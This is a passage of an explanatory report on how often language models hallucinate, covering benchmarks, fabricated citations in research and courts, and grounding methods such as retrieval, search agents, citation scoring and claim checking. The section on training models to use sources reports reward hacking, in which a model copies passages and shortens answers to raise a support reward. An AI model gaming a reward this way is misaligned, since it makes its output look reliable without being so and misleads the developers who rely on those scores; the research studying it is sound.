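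| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 87% |

The two versions have different questions, so subtracting 4.8 from 67 doesn't measure progress exactly. The change probably makes the progress look smaller than it was, since most models score lower on version 1.1. Scores also rose a lot before the change. Doroshenko's newsletter listed a score of 26.17 for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which put it second among 367 entries.

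Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, so developers could have raised their models' scores by training on them. This doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, the average net score of 86 models on the public questions was within 0.2 points of their average on the private ones.

Most of the fall in closed-book errors seems to come from models' greater knowledge rather than from less guessing. GPT-5 was wrong on 49 per cent of the questions and Fable 5.2 on 12 per cent. If Fable 5.2 had the same accuracy but guessed as readily as GPT-5, it would be wrong on 81 per cent of the 21 per cent of questions it did not answer correctly, or 17 per cent of all questions. A higher rate of abstention on those questions accounts only for the remaining drop from 17 to 12 per cent. This estimate is rough because the question sets differ.

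Even these error rates are probably lower than those in ordinary use. Few users tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, and Kalai and colleagues found in experiments that models abstain more when the question states a penalty for errors.

### Knowing the most and guessing the least

Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, but when it doesn't have the answer, it guesses more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon almost never guesses. A model can be accurate and still guess often because accuracy depends largely on what it stored during training, while the hallucination rate depends on how it behaves when it doesn't have the answer.

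Carbon's caution limits how many questions it answers correctly. Fable 5.2, run at different settings, holds the top three places on net score. The third-place score is 64, so Carbon can score no higher than that, and with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, its accuracy can be at most about two-thirds. After Google's models, LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest hallucination rate, at 8 per cent. Its name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can't store many specialist facts, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

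Suppose a cautious model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent. We can compare it with Fable 5.2:

| Per 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Hypothetical cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 600 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 16 |
| Declined or partially correct | 90 | 384 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Correct, as a share of correct and incorrect | 87% | 97% |
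| Net score, 1 point lost per error | 67 | 58 |
| Net score, 9 points lost per error | −29 | 46 |

Fable 5.2 scores higher when the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer, the rule Artificial Analysis uses. The cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 1.8 points. A novelist checking period details might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2. A pharmacist looking up doses would want the cautious model, but would have to find the other 384 answers elsewhere.

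A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that the answers a model gives are right. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for GPT-5. But when Haiku gave a definite answer, it was right only 42 per cent of the time, about the same as GPT-5's 44 per cent. Haiku abstained far more often, so it gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but it also gave far fewer correct ones.

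The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, because it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly. A model that answered nearly every question correctly and got the rest wrong would have a rate of 100 per cent. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1 per cent of the questions, all of which it now declines, its accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 per cent with no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57 to 60 per cent. In the company's overall ranking of models, accuracy has a weight of 10 per cent and avoiding hallucination has 5 per cent, so the combined contribution of the two would fall from 10.04 to 10.00 points.

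In 2025, a model's general ability predicted either measure poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which did better on most other tests. The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### References for 69 biomedical passages

A bibliographic reference contains several claims that anyone with access to a library catalogue can check, whereas an AA-Omniscience answer is usually a single name, date or number. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can supply references without searching.

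In one study, researchers took 69 passages from published papers in ten fields, including cardiology and oncology. They replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder and asked language models to supply the missing title, authors, journal, year and identifying number. The missing reference was real in 19 passages. In the other 50, it was one the researchers had previously identified as fabricated. A model could still succeed on those 50 by naming any real paper, because nobody checked whether the paper supported the text.

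The 26 models came from eight developers and dated from March 2023 to May 2026. Their 24,518 responses fell into four categories:

- In 55.4 per cent, the reference was fabricated, meaning that its title matched nothing in four bibliographic indexes.
- In 30.9 per cent, it was verifiable, with a real title and at least one identifying number that led to the same paper.
- In 12.0 per cent, the title was real but the numbers didn't lead to the paper. One response gave the title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the number of an orthodontics paper.
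- In 1.7 per cent, the model declined.

The fabrication rate ranged from 10.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4 per cent for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. It was 35.3 per cent for the five models released in 2026. The pooled rate of 55.4 per cent depends on which models were selected, so it is a poor guide to any particular model.

Opus 4.8 has a low fabrication rate largely because it declined to answer 52.1 per cent of the time. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, declined less than 3 per cent of the time, and only 13.0 per cent of its references were fabricated. Opus 4.8 ranks first when all responses are counted, but a reference from Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to be real. Topaz and colleagues caution that small differences between models don't mean much, because they didn't test every model on the same number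 of passages or responses.

Naming a real paper was easier than describing it correctly. The next table shows three of the better models.

| Model | Verifiable references | Authors correct, among verifiable references | Correct in every field, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

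Across all the models, verifiable references had the right journal 97.1 per cent of the time and the right year 95.8 per cent, but the right authors only 51.7 per cent. The models typically got the first author right and invented the others, probably because other papers usually cite a work by its first author followed by "et al.", so the later names appear less often in training data. These errors are less serious than a fabricated title, because a reader can still find the paper. But only 31.8 per cent of the 2026 models' responses gave a reference that could go into print unchanged.

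The models didn't seem to be repeating fabrications they had read. For the 50 passages where a fabricated reference had appeared in print, the titles the models gave had little in common with the printed ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same developer. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick produced verifiable references 36.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. This fits the explanation by Kalai and colleagues that models invent references when their parameters can't hold the real ones, though larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

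### Have invented references disappeared?

Two months later, a Stanford University study seemed to show the opposite. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding came from 2023, when William Walters and Esther Isabelle Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They looked for every work it cited and found that 55 per cent of the citations were fake.

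Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that the models rarely fabricated citations. They counted the earlier finding that models fabricate citations among the 22 that had "expired". Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened. In a commentary with the same title, Turner (2026) puts the leading models' fabrication rate at or near zero.

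For the best models, the biomedical study may have been partly out of date when it appeared. Its newest model dates from May 2026, before either GPT-6.1 Sol or Sonnet 5.5, and its pooled results include models from 2023 and several very small ones. The two studies also gave the models different tasks. In a literature review, the model chooses what to cite, so it can limit itself to well-known papers and leave out anything it doesn't remember. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference at a specific point in a given passage, and the model had to supply one or decline.

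Suppose a model can recall a suitable paper for 65 of 100 specific statements and makes one up for the other 35. Its fabrication rate on the biomedical test would be 35 per cent. If someone asked the same model for a review with ten references, it could choose all ten from the 65 papers it knows, and its fabrication rate would be zero.

The studies also define success differently. Queen and Zou fit a trend line to the results of models released at different times, and call a finding expired if the line has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. If the effect is the share of citations that are fake, and it starts at 55 per cent, the finding can expire while 11 per cent are still fake. They note that a finding can expire while some models still show a strong effect, and that some models still fabricate citations. Topaz and colleagues reported the share of responses instead of a trend,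 and counted a title as fabricated if they couldn't find it, which could include a few real but obscure works.

Nobody has run both sets of prompts on the same models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the task. Other results from the Stanford study suggest that the task matters. Hallucinations in niche subjects and invented software package names had declined but not disappeared. In both cases, the user's request determines which fact the model needs, as in the biomedical test. The safest reading is that the best current models seldom invent references when they can choose what to cite, but that asking them for a source for a particular statement remains much riskier.

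### Invented citations in papers and courts

Laboratory tests of what models produce don't measure how many errors people pass on. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections of research. It conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, after a sharp rise that followed the spread of language models. That is 0.13 per cent of all the references audited, but the share for 2025 must be higher because the audit also covers earlier years.

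Even so, it is probably far below the rates in the biomedical test, because authors find many of their references without a chatbot and some check the ones a chatbot gives them. Invented citations were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance and in the work of small and early-career teams. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

There is a running count of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, but no total to compare it with. Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects these decisions, which typically involve citations of cases that don't exist. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on the made-up material. Charlotin states that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all uses of AI in court filings.

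| Date | Cases listed | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| April 2026 | 1,352 | Charlotin |
| May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 12 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

The December count comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reported that courts had written roughly 90 per cent of those decisions in 2025. The copies of the database from spring 2026 show how quickly Charlotin was adding cases. The company Vaquill recorded the October count, which included 1,492 cases in the United States.

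These figures can't give an error rate without the total number of filings that used AI. The 2,184 cases would be 11 per cent of the total if lawyers and people representing themselves had used AI in 20,000 filings, but 0.01 per cent if they had used it in 20 million. The count also leaves out any invented citation that neither the judge nor the opposing side noticed, and it can rise just because courts check more carefully.

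The database grew at a roughly steady pace as it tripled in size between December and October. The counts in the table average about five new cases a day, and the rate was no higher after April than before it. If the use of AI in legal work grew over those months, the share of filings with invented citations may have fallen, but the database isn't enough to confirm this.

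## How do grounding methods give a model something to rely on?

Some grounding methods put evidence into the model's context before it answers. Others look for evidence afterward, then score or correct the answer. Each method adds steps, any of which can fail.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The name RAG, for fetching relevant passages and adding them to the context, comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, who connected a search index of Wikipedia to a small language model. Their system works in five steps:

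1. A program splits the documents into passages. Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, gave 21 million passages of 100 words each.
2. A neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages about similar things should get similar lists.
3. A second network turns the request into an embedding of the same length. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and a higher total means a better match.
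4. The program keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, where *k* was 5 or 10 during training.
5. The language model reads the request together with a passage and predicts the answer token by token.

If *x* is the request, *z* a passage and *y* an answer of *N* tokens, the probability of the answer is

$$p(y\mid x)\;\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_\eta(z\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p_\theta(y_i\mid x,z,y_{1:i-1})$$

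The first factor, $p_\eta(z\mid x)$, is the weight the search step gives a passage. The product is the ordinary formula for an answer's probability, with the passage added to the context. The sum combines the predictions from all passages.

Suppose someone asks for the founding date of a hamlet, and the search keeps two passages. A parish history gives the date as 1852, and a page about a neighbouring village gives that village's founding date, 1861. The passages score 2 and 1, so their weights, which are proportional to *e*² and *e*¹, are 0.73 and 0.27.

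| | Weight | Probability of "1852" | Probability of "1861" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parish history | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Page about the neighbouring village | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The system answers 1852. If the search step had scored the two passages the other way round, the sums would be 0.32 for 1852 and 0.45 for 1861. The system would then give the wrong date, even though it had found the right passage and the language model had read it correctly.

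Lewis and colleagues trained the language model and the network that embeds requests together, using only questions and their answers, with no labels showing which passages to retrieve. Training gave more weight to passages that made the right answer more probable.

The model's parameters still contribute to the answer. In a second version of the system, each token could depend on a different passage. When the system wrote a quiz clue naming two of Hemingway's novels, one passage strongly influenced the word "Sun", but no particular passage mattered for the rest of *The Sun Also Rises*. Lewis and colleagues infer that the title was already stored in the parameters and that a prompt was enough for the model to complete it. An answer generated from a source can therefore also include material from the model's memory, and the reader can't tell which parts came from which.

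Later systems usually put several passages into the context together, without explicit weights, so the model has to resolve any disagreement between them as it writes. The earlier steps can fail too. Splitting a document can separate "it dates from 1852" from the hamlet's name in the passage before. The search can also miss the answer. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of a set of ambiguous questions, and these covered only 56.8 per cent of the answers.

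### Models that run their own searches

A single search works badly when the right query depends on something the model has yet to find. To answer "Which is older, the hamlet or its nearest railway station?", a system must first find out which station is nearest. A search agent handles such questions by writing its own queries. *SmartSearch* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes down its reasoning, issues a query and receives the best-matching pieces of text. It repeats these steps until it has enough information to give a final answer.

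Commercial chatbots work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training data, and it can search several times per request. In an example from the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, the model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. It searches for "claude shannon birth date", receives a Wikipedia page, and gives the date as 30 April 1916 with a citation attached to the sentence.

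Research agents have more tools. The agent in *Harness-1* (2026) can run up to five queries at once, search for exact text, open whole documents and check a claim against documents it has found. It keeps a list of up to 30 documents, rates each by importance, and must verify a document before giving it the highest rating.

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the agent earns one point if its final answer matches the answer key and nothing otherwise. Kalai and colleagues blame this scoring rule for guessing, and here it is used as a training reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* proposes a method that lets the agent finish by replying that it doesn't have enough information.

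Knowing when to stop searching is a separate skill. *AutoSearch* (2026) has the model give a provisional answer after each search during training. If the answer first becomes correct after the third of five searches, the last two count as excessive and lower the reward. If the answer never becomes correct, the model has searched too little. *SAAS* (2026) compares attempts with and without search, and penalises searches for questions the model can answer from its parameters. This saves time and computation, but also trains the model to give more closed-book answers.

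Both methods depend on checking whether an answer is right, so they can guide the agent only in training. On a real question, the agent has to judge for itself, and it may stop because it runs out of context. Under the instructions in *Harness-1*, the agent has 40 turns and must begin wrapping up when its context is 75 per cent full, whether or not it has the evidence. A search agent can fail by writing a poor query, choosing a bad page or stopping too soon. An early mistake also affects later queries. If the agent picks the wrong station, all its later searches may return accurate information about the wrong building.

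### Do the passages contain an answer?

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a test for whether the retrieved context is enough to answer a question. The context is sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context includes only the fact that Ali lives in Paris. This is insufficient, because Ali could live in Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

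The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a web page with a misprinted founding date is sufficient for a question about that date. This is a weakness if we want the truth, but it makes the test practical, because we can apply it without knowing the right answer.

A language model can read the question and the passages and rate the passages "sufficient" or "insufficient". Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its instructions, agreed with human labels in 93 per cent of 115 difficult cases. A cheaper model had to read long contexts in chunks of 1,600 tokens. It rated the whole context sufficient if any one chunk was, so it could miss answers that combine facts from different chunks.

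Abstaining whenever the context is rated insufficient would withhold many correct answers, because leading models answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. Some questions had only two possible answers, some answers came from memory, and in other cases the model added the rest to one missing fact from the passages. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the rating with the model's stated confidence to estimate the risk of a wrong answer. The system abstains when that risk is too high, and its operator can set the limit lower for medical questions than for trivia.

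Researchers disagree about whether an answer from memory should count as a success. Joren and colleagues want the model to answer if the passages and its own knowledge are enough together. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard by requiring the model to rely on the context alone. They ask each question twice, once with a sufficient context and once with a copy in which they have changed the key information. The model makes an error called over-answering if it answers the second version, even correctly, and one called over-abstention if it declines to answer the first. Most of the 39 models they tested over-answered more than they over-abstained. The stricter standard suits a company that wants answers only from its own manuals, but for someone asking a general question, it would count many true answers as failures.

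### Databases and calculators

Passages are a poor source for questions that require counting or arithmetic. If someone asks how many of 4,000 settlements date from before 1700, the total may not appear on any page. If the dates are in a database, the model can write a query for it, and another program runs the query and adds the total to the model's context.

A model can also rely on a program's output for calculations. OpenAI's *deep research* system card describes a search agent that also learned to write Python programs for calculations, data analysis and graphs. Suppose a user asks how long Champlain's crossing took in 1608. The model finds that he left Honfleur on 13 April and arrived off Tadoussac on 3 June, then writes a line of code that subtracts the dates and returns 51 days.

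The arithmetic is almost never the source of the error. If the model used 3 July, when Champlain reached Quebec, the program would return 81 days, which is correct for those dates but doesn't answer the question. A database query can fail in the same way by selecting the year a town was incorporated instead of the year people settled there. To check such an answer, the reader needs to see the query or the code as well as the result. Formal proof checkers also test a model's output with a separate program, but they need no outside document.

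### Answers with citations

A citation shows the reader which passage is supposed to support a sentence. Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark gives a model a question and some numbered passages, and the model writes an answer in which each sentence cites up to three of them. Two measures score the citations using an entailment model, a classifier that returns 1 if a piece of evidence alone establishes a statement and 0 if it doesn't.

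Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. A sentence without a citation scores zero. Citation precision is the share of citations that do useful work. If $\phi$ is the entailment model, *s* a sentence, *C* its set of cited passages and *c* one of them, the citation is irrelevant when

$$\phi(c,s)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C\setminus\{c\},s)=1$$

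A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the remaining passages support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence is fully supported and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a chatbot describes Champlain's voyage in three sentences and cites five passages:

| Sentence | What the cited passages contain | Sentence score (recall) | Citation scores (precision) |
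|---|---|---|---|
| He left Honfleur on 13 April 1608 and arrived off Tadoussac on 3 June. | A gives the departure, B gives the arrival | 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| He reached Quebec on 3 July. | C gives the date, D describes his map of 1612 | 1 | C 1, D 0 |
| He died on Christmas Day 1635. | E describes the fur trade | 0 | E 0 |

Neither A nor B supports the first sentence alone, but both count because the sentence needs them together. D is irrelevant because C is enough. Recall is 2/3, or 67 per cent, and precision is 3/5, or 60 per cent. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into a single score, the harmonic mean:

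$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.60\times 0.67}{0.60+0.67}\approx 0.63$$

The third sentence is true but scores zero because its citation doesn't support it. These measures therefore test faithfulness and can't show whether an answer is factual. They also give no credit for partial support. If D had confirmed that Champlain arrived in July but hadn't given the day, D would still count as irrelevant.

A system can also score almost perfectly by copying the best passage and citing it. Gao and colleagues measure fluency and correctness too, so that a long extract or an incomplete answer loses marks on those measures.

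Some systems write an answer without consulting sources, then attach the best-matching passage to each sentence. The reader cannot tell that the passage played no part in producing the sentence. When Gao and colleagues tried this with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, citation recall on one set of questions was 27 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when the model could use the passages while writing.

### Splitting an answer into claims

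A checker can also work on finished text from any model. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split an answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and look for support for each one in a chosen source such as Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the list of statements in an answer *y* and *C* is the source, the answer's score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[\,C\text{ supports }a\,]$$

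where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A model's overall score is the average over the requests it answers, so abstentions don't affect it. Sentences are too large a unit for this purpose. ChatGPT's biographies in 2023 contained 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

In an example from *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins becomes two claims: that he joined NASA's third group of astronauts in 1963, and that he was the back-up Command Module Pilot for Gemini 7. The second claim could be split again, into his back-up role and his job title. As with the TechCorp summary, the score can depend on how finely the text is divided.

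Outright mistakes in splitting responses into claims seem to be rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 claims with the responses they came from. They found that one claim misstated its response and that the splitting had missed three other claims the responses made.

A checker can also mark a true claim as unsupported because it consults the wrong source. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore checks the claim against Flaherty's Wikipedia page, which doesn't name the director, and marks it unsupported. The film's page would have confirmed it. If the step that splits the text into separate claims had produced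 "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the checker couldn't have identified which film to look up.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with both problems. It takes each claim from an answer, rewrites it so that it makes sense alone, and drops it if it has nothing to do with the question. It then writes a Google query and reads the results, by default five times for each claim, before it returns "supported" or "not supported". A long answer can contain hundreds of claims, so this is slow. Zhao and colleagues propose a cheaper method, BAFE, which tries Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for claims that Wikipedia didn't support. They compared all three with the majority verdict of three people on 786 claims from biographies:

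| Method | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore's figure is low partly because it is meant to measure whether Wikipedia supports a claim, while the people in this comparison could use the whole internet. BAFE did better than SAFE with fewer searches, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated searches mostly returned duplicates and snippets without enough context.

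In all three methods, a language model makes the final judgement about whether the evidence supports the claim. Min and colleagues found that when ChatGPT made this judgement, most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims. A weaker judge, combined with a second test, made more mistakes on individual claims, but it wrongly accepted some and wrongly rejected others. These errors largely cancelled out, so its overall scores for two of the three systems were closer to the human ones. Such a checker is useful for ranking models but less useful to a reader who wants to know whether a particular sentence is safe to repeat.

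### Revising unsupported claims

A system can use the same evidence to correct the text. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, a different group from the one behind ALCE, built a system that takes a passage from any model and returns a corrected version with up to five pieces of evidence. It works through four stages:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the different points in the passage.
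2. A search engine returns five web pages for each question, and the system keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract.
3. The language model works out how the passage and the extract would each answer the question, and compares the two answers.
4. If they disagree, the model changes the passage to match the extract, and otherwise leaves it alone. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.

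One worked example in the model's instructions is a passage about the nasal cycle, in which the nostrils take turns being congested. According to the passage, they switch about every 45 minutes during sleep. The system searches for how often nostrils switch and finds an article that gives an average of about two hours. It changes "45 minutes" to "2 hours" and leaves the rest as it was.

But the extract gives a general average and doesn't mention sleep, so the corrected sentence still goes beyond its evidence. The comparison stage didn't detect this because the question had left out the words "when you sleep". A claim can also go uncorrected if no question covers it. If the article is wrong, the system will replace a true statement with a false one and cite the article as its source.

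The limit on edits keeps a system from replacing the whole passage with the text of a web page. Every word would then have evidence, but the passage would no longer answer the user. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore score a revision on how much of it the evidence supports and how much of the original it preserves.

### Training a model to use its sources

Developers can also reward a model during training for staying close to its sources. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) is an early example. A common reward is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, show that a model can raise this reward without becoming more reliable. If $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that have support, $s_a$ the same share for sentences in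 the model's own words, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

In one collection of answers that people had labelled, 1.9 per cent of copied sentences lacked support, compared with 12.2 per cent of sentences in the models' own words. If the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, then at these rates a model that copies 20 per cent of its sentences gets 0.90 and one that copies 80 per cent gets 0.96, even though the two models' own sentences lack support equally often.

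Models do learn this shortcut. After Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the reward, the copied share of its text rose from 39 to 73 per cent, and its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87 to 99 per cent, but the text contained 28 per cent of the expected answers, down from 46 per cent. A penalty for copying didn't solve the problem, because the model then declined to answer 65 per cent of the questions.

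The alternative from Pham and colleagues gives credit only to sentences that pass three tests. The sentence must be mostly in the model's own words, the passages must support it, and it must not follow from the question alone. The last test removes empty statements such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The usual training algorithm gives every sentence in an answer the same credit, so a copied sentence can get credit for the good sentences around it. Their method scores each sentence separately. In their tests, the trained models wrote more supported sentences of their own and fewer unsupported ones, though the method still depends on the checker that judges support.

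Search agents can also get around such rewards through their choice of evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which deals with medical questions, points out that an agent could retrieve very little, so that it has few sources to be faithful to, or so much that almost any claim is supported somewhere. It therefore rewards a correct answer only if the retrieved text entails the agent's claims about the evidence. In *GRACE* (2026), rewarding only correct answers improved a small Qwen3 model's answers but lowered the share of its reasoning steps that were faithful to the context from about 68 to 64 per cent. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both.

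How well a model learns to abstain depends on its training examples. Zhang and colleagues found that if the answerable questions come from one dataset and the unanswerable ones from another, a model can learn to tell the datasets apart instead of checking whether the evidence is there. Developers can remove that clue by using the same questions with and without the key information, as Ahmed and colleagues did by pairing one question with different images. Adding more examples of abstaining reduced unsupported answers but also made models decline questions that their passages answered.

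## How much more reliable is output that has a source?

Few studies compare the same model's answers to the same questions with and without a source. In one that does, access to a search engine more than halved the share of unsupported claims from one leading model but cut it by only a quarter for another.

### The same questions with and without search

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One is whether a court would admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had talked the night before of visiting a city 1,000 miles away. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims, even if the model being tested has no search tool.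 To save money, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming, and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer.

A claim counts as a hallucination if its citation doesn't match a real source, or if the source doesn't fully support it. Some true claims therefore fail, because the citation gives the wrong year or the source supports them only in part. Admitting uncertainty doesn't count against the model. Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

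| Share hallucinated | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming (whole answers) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

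The last row gives the paper's headline figures, but these average a share of claims with a share of whole answers. In the three subjects judged claim by claim, search reduced the rate from 71 to 31 per cent for Opus 4.5 and from 61 to 46 per cent for GPT-5.2.

Most of the gain came from research papers and medical guidelines. In law, search helped Opus 4.5 a little and GPT-5.2 not at all, but GPT-5.2 did improve with longer reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting and without search, it hallucinated in 25.7 per cent of legal claims, ten percentage points lower than at its default setting with search. Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45 per cent at every reasoning setting.

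The rates without search are high partly because the models had to supply citations from memory, which also made the biomedical reference test so hard. A model that answered the same questions without citations could have failed in fewer ways. The questions were also meant to be difficult. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, GPT-5 with search scored 95.1 per cent, and Fan and colleagues considered that test nearly solved for models that can search. A user with an everyday question should expect far fewer errors than the table suggests.

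### How good is the judge?

The judge is a program built around GPT-5-mini. For each claim it searches Google up to five times, stopping when a language model rates the evidence as sufficient. It opens web pages and PDFs and reads the most relevant 1,500 words or so. SAFE, the search-based checker described earlier, uses only the short extracts in the search results, so it can miss evidence deep inside a document.

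Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed on 93.5 per cent of verdicts about whether the source existed as cited and 92.5 per cent of verdicts about whether it supported the claim. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0 per cent of verdicts about existence and 87.9 per cent of verdicts about support, while SAFE matched it on 94.0 and 81.8 per cent.

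The judge therefore disagreed with people on about one content verdict in eight. If all these disagreements were false alarms, the true hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 with search on research papers would be about 18 per cent instead of 29.6, and if all were missed hallucinations, it would be about 42 per cent. The drop from 84 per cent is much too large to be explained by the judge's errors, but the two-point rise for GPT-5.2 in law could be.

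### Real sources that don't support the claim

For research papers, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the citation failed. Subtracting those failures from the total leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't fully support.

| Claims about research papers | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
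| Citation doesn't match a real source | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Real source, claim not fully supported | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Real source, claim supported | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

Search removed most of the bad citations for both models. But GPT-5.2 still attached nearly half of its claims to real papers that didn't fully support them, almost the same share as without search. These errors are harder to catch than invented references because the link leads to a real paper with the right title, and the reader has to read it to find the problem. For example, one claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but says the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when it consists of questions that must have answers that don't change over time.

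The likely cause is that the models found the papers but couldn't read them. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Titles and abstracts are all over the web, but details of a method may appear only in the full text, so a model that has seen only the abstract has to fill in those details from memory or leave them out. Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which Fan and colleagues think explains much of the difference between them. If they are right, Opus 4.5 did better partly because it used sources it could read.

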